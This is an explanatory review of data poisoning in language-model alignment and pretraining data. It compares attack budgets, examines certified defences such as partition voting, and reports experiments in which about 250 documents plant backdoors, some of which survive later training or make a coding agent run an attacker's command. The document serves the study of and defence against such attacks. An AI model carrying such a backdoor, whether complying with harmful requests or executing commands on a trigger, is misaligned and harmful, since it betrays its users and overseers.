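# Are limited-budget attack models realistic for poisoning internet-scale alignment data?

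## What is an attack budget, and which data does it apply to?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, before large language models existed, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, give attackers far more opportunity because developers train them on more text than anyone can read, much of it from websites that strangers control.

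No defence can protect a model from an attacker who writes all of its training data. Any defence that comes with a proof must therefore assume a limit on the attacker, called the attack budget, such as a maximum number of bad examples or a maximum fraction of the dataset. The proof, or certificate, shows that a prediction or a whole model stays the same, or nearly so, under every attack within the budget, but it guarantees nothing about an attack even one example larger. Whether certificates offer protection in practice therefore depends on whether real attackers stay within the budgets, which depends partly on websites, contractors and prices.

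### Where the data comes from

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and different people supply the data at each. The makers of most leading models publish little about this data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole pipeline.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Most of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies a couple of billion web pages in a typical month and gives the copies away. The starting point was 104 of these archives, which held 252.6 billion documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language cut them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix, which also included scientific papers, code and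 Wikipedia, held 3.87 billion documents, and 76.1% of its tokens came from Common Crawl. Everyone who runs a website, or can write on someone else's, is in effect a supplier of pretraining data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on instructions x paired with good responses y, and training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to instruction x. Olmo 3's chat models had 2,152,112 of these examples. For 302,406 of them, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot. Other language models wrote many of the responses, and the Olmo team replaced those from older models with newer ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A stranger may therefore have written the prompt without any control over the response. Other developers hire people to write examples. *Poisoning Attacks on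 LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) points out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join.

The last kind of data is preference data: records of which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out the two main ways to use it. One trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training lowers

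−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO, then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The other way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. It keeps the formula but puts β log( π(y | x) / π_sft(y | x) ) in place of the score, a measure of how much likelier the chatbot now makes an answer than it did after SFT (β is a constant that sets the strength of the effect). In both methods, an attacker who swaps the two answers in a pair reverses the direction in which that pair pushes. Under DPO the push lands on the chatbot itself. With a reward model it lands on the scorer, and reaches the chatbot only through the scores.

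People judged the pairs of answers in many older public datasets. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes several, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, part of which Anthropic collected during training. Newer datasets such as Olmo 3's DPO set, which has 259,922 prompts, use models to write the answers. The Olmo 3 team picked the winner in each pair either by asking GPT-4.1 or by a fixed rule that a large model's answer beats a very small model's. Cost favours this method. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-made preference data at equal dollar budgets. The machine-made data reached high win rates for as little as $200 to $400, and on helpfulness human data caught up only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger. A pipeline that uses machine-made preferences has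 no annotators for an attacker to bribe, though the prompts may still come from outside. Companies with a live product can also collect ratings from their users, which lets anyone who signs up judge answers.

Alignment data is data that shapes how a model behaves towards people. Few would dispute that it includes instruction examples, preference comparisons and user feedback. Only about 5% of Olmo 3's SFT prompts carry a safety label, but all of them show the model how to respond to a request. Pretraining text is harder to classify. Most web pages have little bearing on a chatbot's conduct, but some may have a good deal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that the way pretraining text talks about AI influences how aligned the resulting model is. Developers also mix instruction data into earlier training. Between pretraining and SFT, Olmo 3 went through a stage of 100 billion tokens, about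 6% of which were instruction data. Web text that influences behaviour towards people therefore counts as alignment data too, and a developer who guards only the fine-tuning sets leaves that text exposed to poisoning.

### What the attacker wants

A budget means little until one knows what the attacker is trying to buy with it.

The most studied aim of poisoning a language model is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Sanderson and colleagues add the trigger to harmful questions and measure the share that the final model complies with.

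An attacker may instead want to change the claims or recommendations the model makes to every user, without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this with pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. They tested whether a poisoned model assigned higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statements with the names swapped. A cruder aim is to make the model worse at everything, which security researchers call an availability attack. NIST notes that the simplest version, mislabelling examples, may require changing a large percentage of the data, and that developers can usually detect such attacks because standard performance measures drop.

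A certificate can rule out one of these aims without ruling out another. For example, a proof that average accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point would rule out general damage, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor that works every time, because inputs with the trigger make up almost none of the average.

### Share, count, money and access

Researchers state attack budgets in several ways. A share budget, written ε, is a fraction of the training data. Sanderson and colleagues give the attacker a separate ε for each training stage. A count budget, written K, is an absolute number of examples. Souly and colleagues use this kind, and found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes. A money budget limits what the attacker can spend. It suits Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' estimate that $60 would once have bought control of 0.01% of certain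 web-scale image datasets.

An access budget limits what the attacker can reach: which sources, accounts or fields, and for how long. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the web as any visitor can, does not know which pages a crawler will fetch, and never touches the training pipeline. NIST describes "clean-label" attackers, who can submit examples but cannot choose the labels. The WildChat user whose question GPT-4.1 answers is in much the same position. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers studying fine-tuning most often assume that the attacker can insert training data but cannot touch the model's parameters. This is also an access budget, and it does not specify how much data the attacker can insert.

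These four limits are not interchangeable, because how they compare depends on the size of the dataset. Common Crawl's September 2026 archive holds 2.17 billion pages, so a 0.1% share of it is about 2.2 million pages. The same share of 100,000 preference pairs is 100 pairs. A dataset of 100,000 pairs is a realistic size, since *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses preference sets of 61,135 and 259,922 pairs.

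| Dataset | Size | A 0.1% share | 250 examples as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, September 2026 | 2.17 billion pages | 2.2 million | 0.00001% |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | 2,152,112 prompts | 2,152 | 0.01% |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | 259,922 prompts | 260 | 0.1% |
| Illustrative preference set | 100,000 pairs | 100 | 0.25% |
| UltraFeedback, a public preference set | 61,135 pairs | 61 | 0.4% |

Poisoning the same fraction of a dataset can take far more effort for web pages than for preference data. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, or about 65 pages per domain. An attacker would need to control every page on about 33,000 average domains to poison 0.1% of the archive, whereas a single annotator could mislabel 100 preference pairs. An ε of 0.1% therefore gives the attacker a generous budget for web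 pages but a small one for preference data. A fixed K does the opposite, because its share of the dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

A share is ambiguous unless its unit is given. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the Olmo team drew its pretraining data, 0.11% of the documents in the final mix and 0.04% of that mix's tokens. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction tuning, gives its attacker about 1% of the examples. In a typical configuration, that is 10 pairs, which hold 1.8% of the training tokens. Using only a subset of the data as the denominator can be even more misleading. Sanderson and colleagues count their SFT budget against the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so a 2% budget is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the 24,500 examples in the full SFT set.

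Processing also changes how many copies of a poisoned page reach the model. Duplicate removal can collapse a thousand identical pages into one. The Olmo team's recipe then repeats the web pages that its quality classifier scores highest, up to seven times, so a poisoned page with a high enough score would appear in the training data several times.

Converting a sum of money into a number of poisoned examples requires two more quantities. One is the price c of a single attempt, such as a comment, a domain or an hour of an annotator's time. The other is the inclusion probability p, the chance that content placed on the web ends up in the final training set. Graf and colleagues use p to calculate that getting n poisoned documents into the corpus takes about n/p attempts. If p is one in a thousand, 250 documents take 250,000 attempts. An attacker who spends M can therefore expect roughly K =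 pM/c poisoned examples, which make up a share ε = K/N of a dataset with N examples. Access also limits the number of attempts, because an attacker with money left can still run out of pages or accounts to use. Both c and p depend on the route into the data, so there is no general conversion from dollars to ε.

### What would make a budget realistic

A budget assumption has to bound what attackers can do, but many budgets in the literature are just the values at which an experiment worked or a proof succeeded. The bound also has to hold across the whole pipeline. When Sanderson and colleagues split a fixed amount of poison between SFT and DPO, the attack did better than when they used it all at either stage, so limits that look safe for each stage separately do not guarantee that the total is safe.

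The defender must also be able to check the budget, and can sometimes do so by checking how many examples an attacker could reach. Counting the poisoned examples directly isn't feasible, because a defender who could find them would delete them, and NIST warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. Suppose a company buys 100,000 preference pairs and lets no annotator label more than 500. A budget of K = 1,000 then holds as long as attackers control at most two annotators, which the company can investigate by looking at identities, payments and patterns of agreement. The access limit the company enforces becomes a count limit that a proof can use. Nobody has a comparable record of who controls the 33.1 million domains in a web crawl.

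Finally, the budget has to produce a useful guarantee. Guarantees are easiest to prove for small budgets, but attackers can also exceed those most easily. A certificate against ten bad pages in 2.17 billion could be sound and still useless against someone able to place thousands. Defending against a large budget can make the model worse. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit the influence of any single example, protects against poisoning, but NIST notes that it may also make the model less accurate. A defender who raises the budget ε until it covers every plausible attacker may end up with a guarantee for a model that is too inaccurate to use.

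## What do provable defences guarantee, and against how many bad examples?

The oldest mathematical treatment of a share budget comes from statistics. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how well one can estimate a quantity when most observations are sound and a small fraction could be anything. In his model, now called ε-contamination, every observation comes from the mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN,

where X is the clean distribution and N is a distribution of the adversary's choosing. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, contrast Huber's adversary, who adds bad points without seeing the good ones, with a stronger one. The stronger adversary inspects all n clean points, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. Huber's adversary is roughly in the position of someone who adds pages to the web without knowing what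 else a crawler will collect, while the stronger one resembles an insider at a data vendor who can edit the finished dataset.

### Why some error always remains

A simple example is estimating the mean of a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1. A single extreme value can shift the ordinary average by any amount, but the median is much harder to move. If the adversary controls 1% of the points and puts them all far to the right, the median of the whole sample moves to the point that has about 50.5% of the clean data below it, an error of 0.013 standard deviations. With 10% of the points, the adversary can push the error to 0.14.

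Collecting more data does not remove this error. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two bell curves whose means differ slightly. The adversary can mix different noise into each so that both mixtures become exactly the same distribution. Even with infinitely many samples, no one could then tell which bell curve was the real one. At ε = 1% this is possible for means up to about 0.025 apart, so every method must be wrong by at least half of that, about 0.013, in one of the two cases. The median achieves this error, so no method can beat it in this setting.

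The adversary must also control less than half of the data. At ε = 1/2, the adversary can supply a second bell curve, centred anywhere, with as many points as the real one, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which curve is real.

Guarantees are weaker when the clean data may not follow a bell curve. If the analyst knows only that its variance is bounded, the unavoidable error grows with √ε instead of ε, so 1% contamination can shift the estimate by around a tenth of a standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a family of distributions in which a single value, appearing in a fraction ε of the data, reveals the mean. An adversary who can alter that fraction can delete those points and remove all information about the mean. Much of what a language model learns is rare in this way, such as facts about a small company or the right response to an unusual request, and a guarantee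 about the bulk of the data does not protect it.

### Certifying one answer by vote

Developers usually want to know whether poisoning could have changed a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way to prove, for any classifier, that poisoning could not have changed the answer as long as the number of bad examples stays below a limit.

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, to every training example, and use the number to assign the example to one of S parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example never moves another.
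2. Train a separate model on each part. Sort the data and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Put the question to all S models and return the answer with the most votes.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's and halve the difference. The result is the number of insertions or deletions that the answer is certain to survive.

The halving in the last step follows from the worst case. One inserted example lands in one part and can change at most one model. If that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, the gap narrows by two. The answer is therefore safe against K inserted examples if

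(winner's votes) − (runner-up's votes) ≥ 2K + 1,

or 2K if the tie-breaking rule happens to favour the winner. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another.

The proof doesn't depend on how skilfully the attacker writes the bad examples, and it doesn't require the defender to start with clean data. The defender counts the votes of the trained models, which an attacker may already have poisoned. If the winning margin is large enough, every dataset within K changes of the training set gives the same answer, including the clean dataset if the attacker stayed within budget. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

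Levine and Feizi's own tests, now of historical interest, used small images. They split 60,000 handwritten digits among 3,000 models, or 20 images each. The individual models were right only 49.5% of the time, but their vote was right 93.4% of the time, and half of the test images were safe against 509 insertions or deletions. Photographs of ten kinds of object were much harder. With 50 models, half of the test images were safe against nine changes. With 250 models, that figure fell to five and accuracy fell from 70% to 56%, because each model had too few photographs to learn from. With S models, the certified budget cannot exceed S/2, and adding models helps only while each can still learn the task from its own part of the data.

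### Certifying against 250 documents takes 500 models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* planted backdoors with 250 documents. Under the rule above, certifying an answer against that many inserted documents takes a margin of 500 votes, or 501 if ties go to the attacker. The developer therefore needs at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree, which they rarely do. If 70% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the margin is half the number of models, so the developer needs about 1,000.

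For a language model trained from scratch, splitting the data among 500 models need not raise the total training computation, because each model is trained on only one five-hundredth of the data. The main problem is quality. With a corpus of five trillion tokens, each model gets ten billion. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of roughly 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to produce each token.

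Pretraining one good model on everything and making 500 fine-tuned versions of it would take much less compute. The guarantee would still cover the fine-tuning data, but it would no longer cover pretraining, because a poisoned web page in the shared model's training data could influence all 500 votes at once.

Smaller leaks between parts break the proof in the same way. Levine and Feizi had to correct an image-processing step, inherited from earlier code, that adjusted the images in each part using statistics from the whole dataset. Web pipelines have many steps like this. For example, when a developer removes duplicates across an entire crawl, an attacker's page may determine which of two near-copies is kept, and so change a part that the attacker's page never enters. A sound certificate for pretraining would have to account for duplicate removal, quality filtering and every other step before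 the split.

Certifying against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data is harder still. To certify against a fraction ε of N examples, a developer needs at least 2εN models, which leaves each model with at most 1/(2ε) examples. For a budget of 0.1%, that is 500 examples per model, however large the dataset is. That might be enough to fine-tune a model for a narrow task, but 500 web pages are too few to pretrain a language model. Splitting by document therefore cannot certify a useful pretrained model against a 0.1% share.

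The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that a single bad example can take full control of a model. If backdooring each small model instead took about 250 documents, as it did for the single models in the experiments, controlling 251 models would take around 63,000 documents. The real protection is probably well above the certified figure, though nobody has tested this at scale, and an attacker might do better by designing the documents against the vote.

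### Counting websites or annotators instead

The budget can be counted in websites instead of documents. Levine and Feizi allow any hash function that depends only on the example, and the example can include a record of its source. If the developer hashes the domain name instead of the text, all pages from one website go into the same part, so one website can change at most one vote. A unanimous answer from the same 501 models is then certified against 250 hostile websites, however many pages each has.

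The gain is even clearer for preference data. In the earlier example, a company has 100,000 preference pairs, at most 500 from each annotator, and no more than two hostile annotators. If the company splits the data by pair, it has to withstand 1,000 bad pairs, so it needs at least 2,001 models, each trained on about 50 pairs, and they must all agree. If it splits by annotator, it has to withstand only two bad units, so it needs a margin of five votes. With 21 models trained on about 4,800 pairs each, a vote of 13 to 8 is enough.

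This works only if the attacker cannot easily multiply or borrow identities. One person with ten annotator accounts counts as ten annotators. Someone who buys 251 domains exceeds a budget of 250, and so does someone who leaves a comment on 251 honest websites, because every site that carries the attacker's text counts as a bad unit. Very large sites are a different problem. A platform with millions of users has one domain name, so all their text goes into one part, and a single hostile user may spoil that part's vote. Splitting by author would be better, but a web crawler often cannot identify the author.

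### The lethal dose conjecture

In every version of the method, the certified budget depends on how little data a model needs to learn the task. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that this is true of all possible defences. For a given question, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learning method answers correctly with some fixed probability. Under this conjecture, an attacker who can add and remove examples in a training set of size N needs to change only about N/n of them, up to a constant factor, to reduce any learning method to guessing.

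The intuition is that if a learner needs n examples to learn anything useful, and one example in n is bad, a typical draw of n examples contains a bad one. Voting comes close to this limit. If the data is split into N/n parts of n examples each, every model has just enough data to be right more often than not, so the vote can survive some constant fraction of N/n bad examples. If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, and the way to tolerate more poison is to find models that learn from less data. When Wang and colleagues made their image models learn more efficiently, the certified budget roughly doubled on photographs and more than tripled on traffic signs, without a loss of accuracy.

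The conjecture has been proved for some simple problems, including matching k groups of inputs to k labels, memorising a list of unrelated facts, and sorting points drawn from several bell curves, but not for language models.

The conjecture also seems to clash with the 250-document result. If 10,000 clean examples teach a behaviour, the conjecture implies that a dataset of one million can tolerate around 100 bad examples, and a dataset of 100 million around 10,000. Yet about 250 documents were enough to poison even the larger models, which had trained on more data.

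One answer is that the conjecture concerns the best possible defence. Training a single model in the ordinary way on all of the data is not a defence. The conjecture does not imply that such a model will tolerate anything close to N/n bad examples, so a backdoor in one is not evidence against the conjecture.

The value of n depends on the question, and a prompt containing a backdoor trigger is an unusual question. The memorisation problem is an extreme case. Suppose there are m equally common inputs whose answers are unrelated. Each input appears about once in every m examples, so learning its answer takes about m examples. By the conjecture, the attacker needs to change about N/m examples, which is the number of clean examples of that input in the dataset. Similarly, if a trigger appears in a fraction q of the clean data, the attacker needs about qN bad examples. For a string of characters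 that the attacker made up, qN is close to zero however large N becomes, so a small fixed number of bad documents outweighs the clean evidence at any scale, which is what the experiments found.

In the memorisation problem, though, nothing learned from other inputs helps with this one, whereas language models generalise. A model can learn from millions of ordinary prompts that a stray string of characters should not change its answer. If that lesson carries over to the trigger, then n is just the number of examples needed to learn the ordinary behaviour, and there could be a defence that tolerates more bad examples as the dataset grows. Voting among separately trained models would be such a defence, because most of the models would never have seen the trigger, would answer as usual, and would outvote the few that had.

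So the fixed-count result fits the conjecture on either view, but the two views have different consequences for a defender. If the model only needs to keep behaving normally under attack, for example by refusing a harmful request, general clean data can protect it. General knowledge may not help much when the attacker is spreading a claim about a company that only 40 web pages mention, and the attacker may need only to outnumber those 40 pages.

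N/n is also the dose for a single prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to reduce a model's overall accuracy, since the examples that break one prediction may leave others intact. Levine and Feizi's figures also overestimate such attackers, because they allow the attacker a new full budget for each test image.

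### Certified budgets for language models

Several other kinds of proof aim at the same guarantee, some without a vote. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) train one model and, at each step, calculate lower and upper bounds on every parameter under all allowed changes to the data. An answer is safe if no parameter values within those bounds change it. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, this took seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a vote among 3,000 models, but the vote gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. The bounds also loosen as networks become wider or deeper, so the method looks less promising for language models.

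Another approach adds randomness to training so that no small group of examples can have much effect. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the data with random noise. Their budget separately limits how many examples the attacker can alter, how much each one can change, and how much the attacker can alter the test input, where a backdoor's trigger would go. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains certificates from differentially private training. The defender still has to train many models to estimate how often each answer occurs, and the tests used the same small image datasets as Levine and Feizi.

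*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) offers the certificates that come closest to alignment data. Ghitu and Wicker adapted voting to models that write text, where changing one token can change everything after it. Their models vote on each token in turn. They certify *stability*, which means that no attack within the budget can change the text, and *validity*, which means that no such attack can produce a particular harmful text.

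Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, and 12 choose "Sorry", seven choose "I" and one chooses "Sure". An attacker who controls three models can replace "Sorry" with "I", so the word is stable against only two bad examples. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker has to control seven models.

Ghitu and Wicker got their largest certified budget when they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a separate small set of added weights on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The maximum for 500 models is 250, so the models were almost unanimous on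 at least half of the requests. Their vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them in parallel would bring it back down but require much more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered the median budget to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

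The budgets for preference data were far smaller. Ghitu and Wicker used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data to train 20 copies each of three models with DPO, so the certified budget for a single prompt under a plain vote could not exceed nine examples. The table shows how often the first token of a reply was provably stable. In the run-off version, all the copies vote again to choose between the two leading tokens. The last column gives the average number of tokens at the start of a reply that the run-off version could certify against nine bad examples.

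| Model | Plain vote, K = 1 | Plain vote, K = 9 | Run-off, K = 1 | Run-off, K = 9 | Stable tokens, run-off, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 42.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 53.9% | 1.3 |

Validity held up better, and against nine bad examples the plain method could rule out the harmful reply for an average of eight or nine tokens. That rose to 21 or more when the attacker had to spread a single budget over a batch of 100 prompts, which is more realistic than a fresh budget for each. But nine pairs would be 0.009% of a set of 100,000, and one annotator with 500 pairs to label could poison more than fifty times that many. All of these certificates also take the pretrained model as given, so they don't cover poison in web text.

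Ghitu and Wicker then tested an actual attack, far larger than any they could certify against. They poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models, but at most 5.7% of the time against the vote among 20 models. Because the poison was spread over the whole dataset, all 20 models had probably trained on some of it. The vote may have worked because each model misbehaved on fewer than half of the prompts, and seldom on the same ones as the others. An attack strong enough to sway most of the models on the same prompt would still succeed.

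## Does an attacker need a share of the data or a fixed number of documents?

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually set the attacker's budget as a share of the data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through ordinary SFT and DPO. They tried four goals: making a model output nonsense after a trigger, changing the claims it makes, getting it to reveal its prompt, and making it comply with harmful requests. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the first three effects were still measurable after the later training, and the nonsense attack persisted even when poison made up 0.001% of the data.

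If an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger dataset. At about 1,700 tokens per document, 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is roughly 155,000 documents, and 0.1% of five trillion tokens is about three million. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a share of 0.1% was always the same amount of poison, and their experiment couldn't show whether the share or the amount mattered.

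### 250 documents were enough at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

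Souly and colleagues poisoned training data to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text visibly breaks down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size and dataset size. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

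| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the attack didn't need more poisoned documents to succeed against it. Assuming that an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data overstates what this attack requires against the largest model by a factor of about 600.

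The backdoors also appeared at about the same point in each run. Because the poison was spread evenly, halfway through training models of different sizes had all seen about half the poisoned documents, but very different amounts of clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the learning curves of all the models overlapped.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its training. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model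 needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Poison from the web would rarely be this concentrated, so the effect offers developers little protection.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples made up less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

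For GPT-3.5-turbo, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with K poisoned examples in a dataset of N:

success ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^K).

To find the K that reaches a target success rate a, take logarithms twice:

K ≈ [ln ln(N/2) − ln ln(1/a)] / ln(1/0.9).

The formula uses only the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five to the number of poisoned examples needed. It is rough, since it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the attack took 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so extrapolating this one to a web crawl would be unwise. Their formula for the Pythia runs does not include dataset size.

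### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

Part of the explanation is that, in ordinary training, each update moves the model by a step size η times the average push from a batch of b examples. One poisoned example therefore contributes a push with weight η/b each time the model passes over the data, and K of them contribute Kη/b in total, regardless of the dataset size N. Doubling the clean data doubles the number of updates but doesn't shrink the push from any poisoned example.

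The result would be different if every update averaged over the whole dataset. With a fixed number of updates T, the poison's total weight would be TηK/N, which is proportional to its share of the data. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested both cases by doubling the clean data while keeping a handful of poisoned examples fixed. The attack success rate fell to 0% when every update used the whole dataset, but reached as much as 71% in individual runs when they trained on the same data in small batches. Language-model developers train in batches, so the number of poisoned documents is the more natural unit for them.

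The arithmetic leaves out refinements such as adaptive step sizes, but it also fits a result from Souly and colleagues. When they cut the learning rate η to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

Clean data could still weaken a backdoor if it contained evidence against it. For a trigger that the attacker made up, it contains almost none, as the discussion of the lethal dose conjecture suggested. Souly and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding such evidence in their fine-tuning experiments on Llama, because they always used as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned answers to them, and enlarged the dataset with harmless requests. They showed that unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but 100 times as many refusals might have weakened it.

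Model size may also matter, because larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out any dilution from the extra clean data. The main pretraining experiments increased model size and dataset size together, so they cannot fully separate these effects. But the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were about equally vulnerable when trained on half and on twice the usual amount of data, which suggests that dilution is weak over at least a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

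### Later training can weaken a backdoor

Clean data weakens an attack more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language switch slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every attack had started near 100% success. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

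They also simulated alignment training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought the rate on Pythia almost to zero. This test favours the defender, because the training directly contradicts the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would not usually have examples aimed at it.

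However, safety training directly opposes one common attack goal, making a model comply with harmful requests. This may be why that goal fared worst in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Sanderson and colleagues saw something similar after poisoning the SFT stage. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples produced a success rate above 90%, but clean DPO disabled a backdoor planted at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Other backdoors last longer. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in a software agent from 100% to between 40% and 49%, and some of the effect remained after reinforcement learning.

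Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to give a model a gibberish backdoor by the end of pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives a realistic sequence of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so it could take more documents to backdoor a finished chatbot.

### Harder goals take more poison

Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could teach. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which a coding agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 short documents. They then trained the models into agents with clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

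The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The clean training barely affected the stronger backdoor, whose rate was 92.0% after SFT and 91.3% after DPO.

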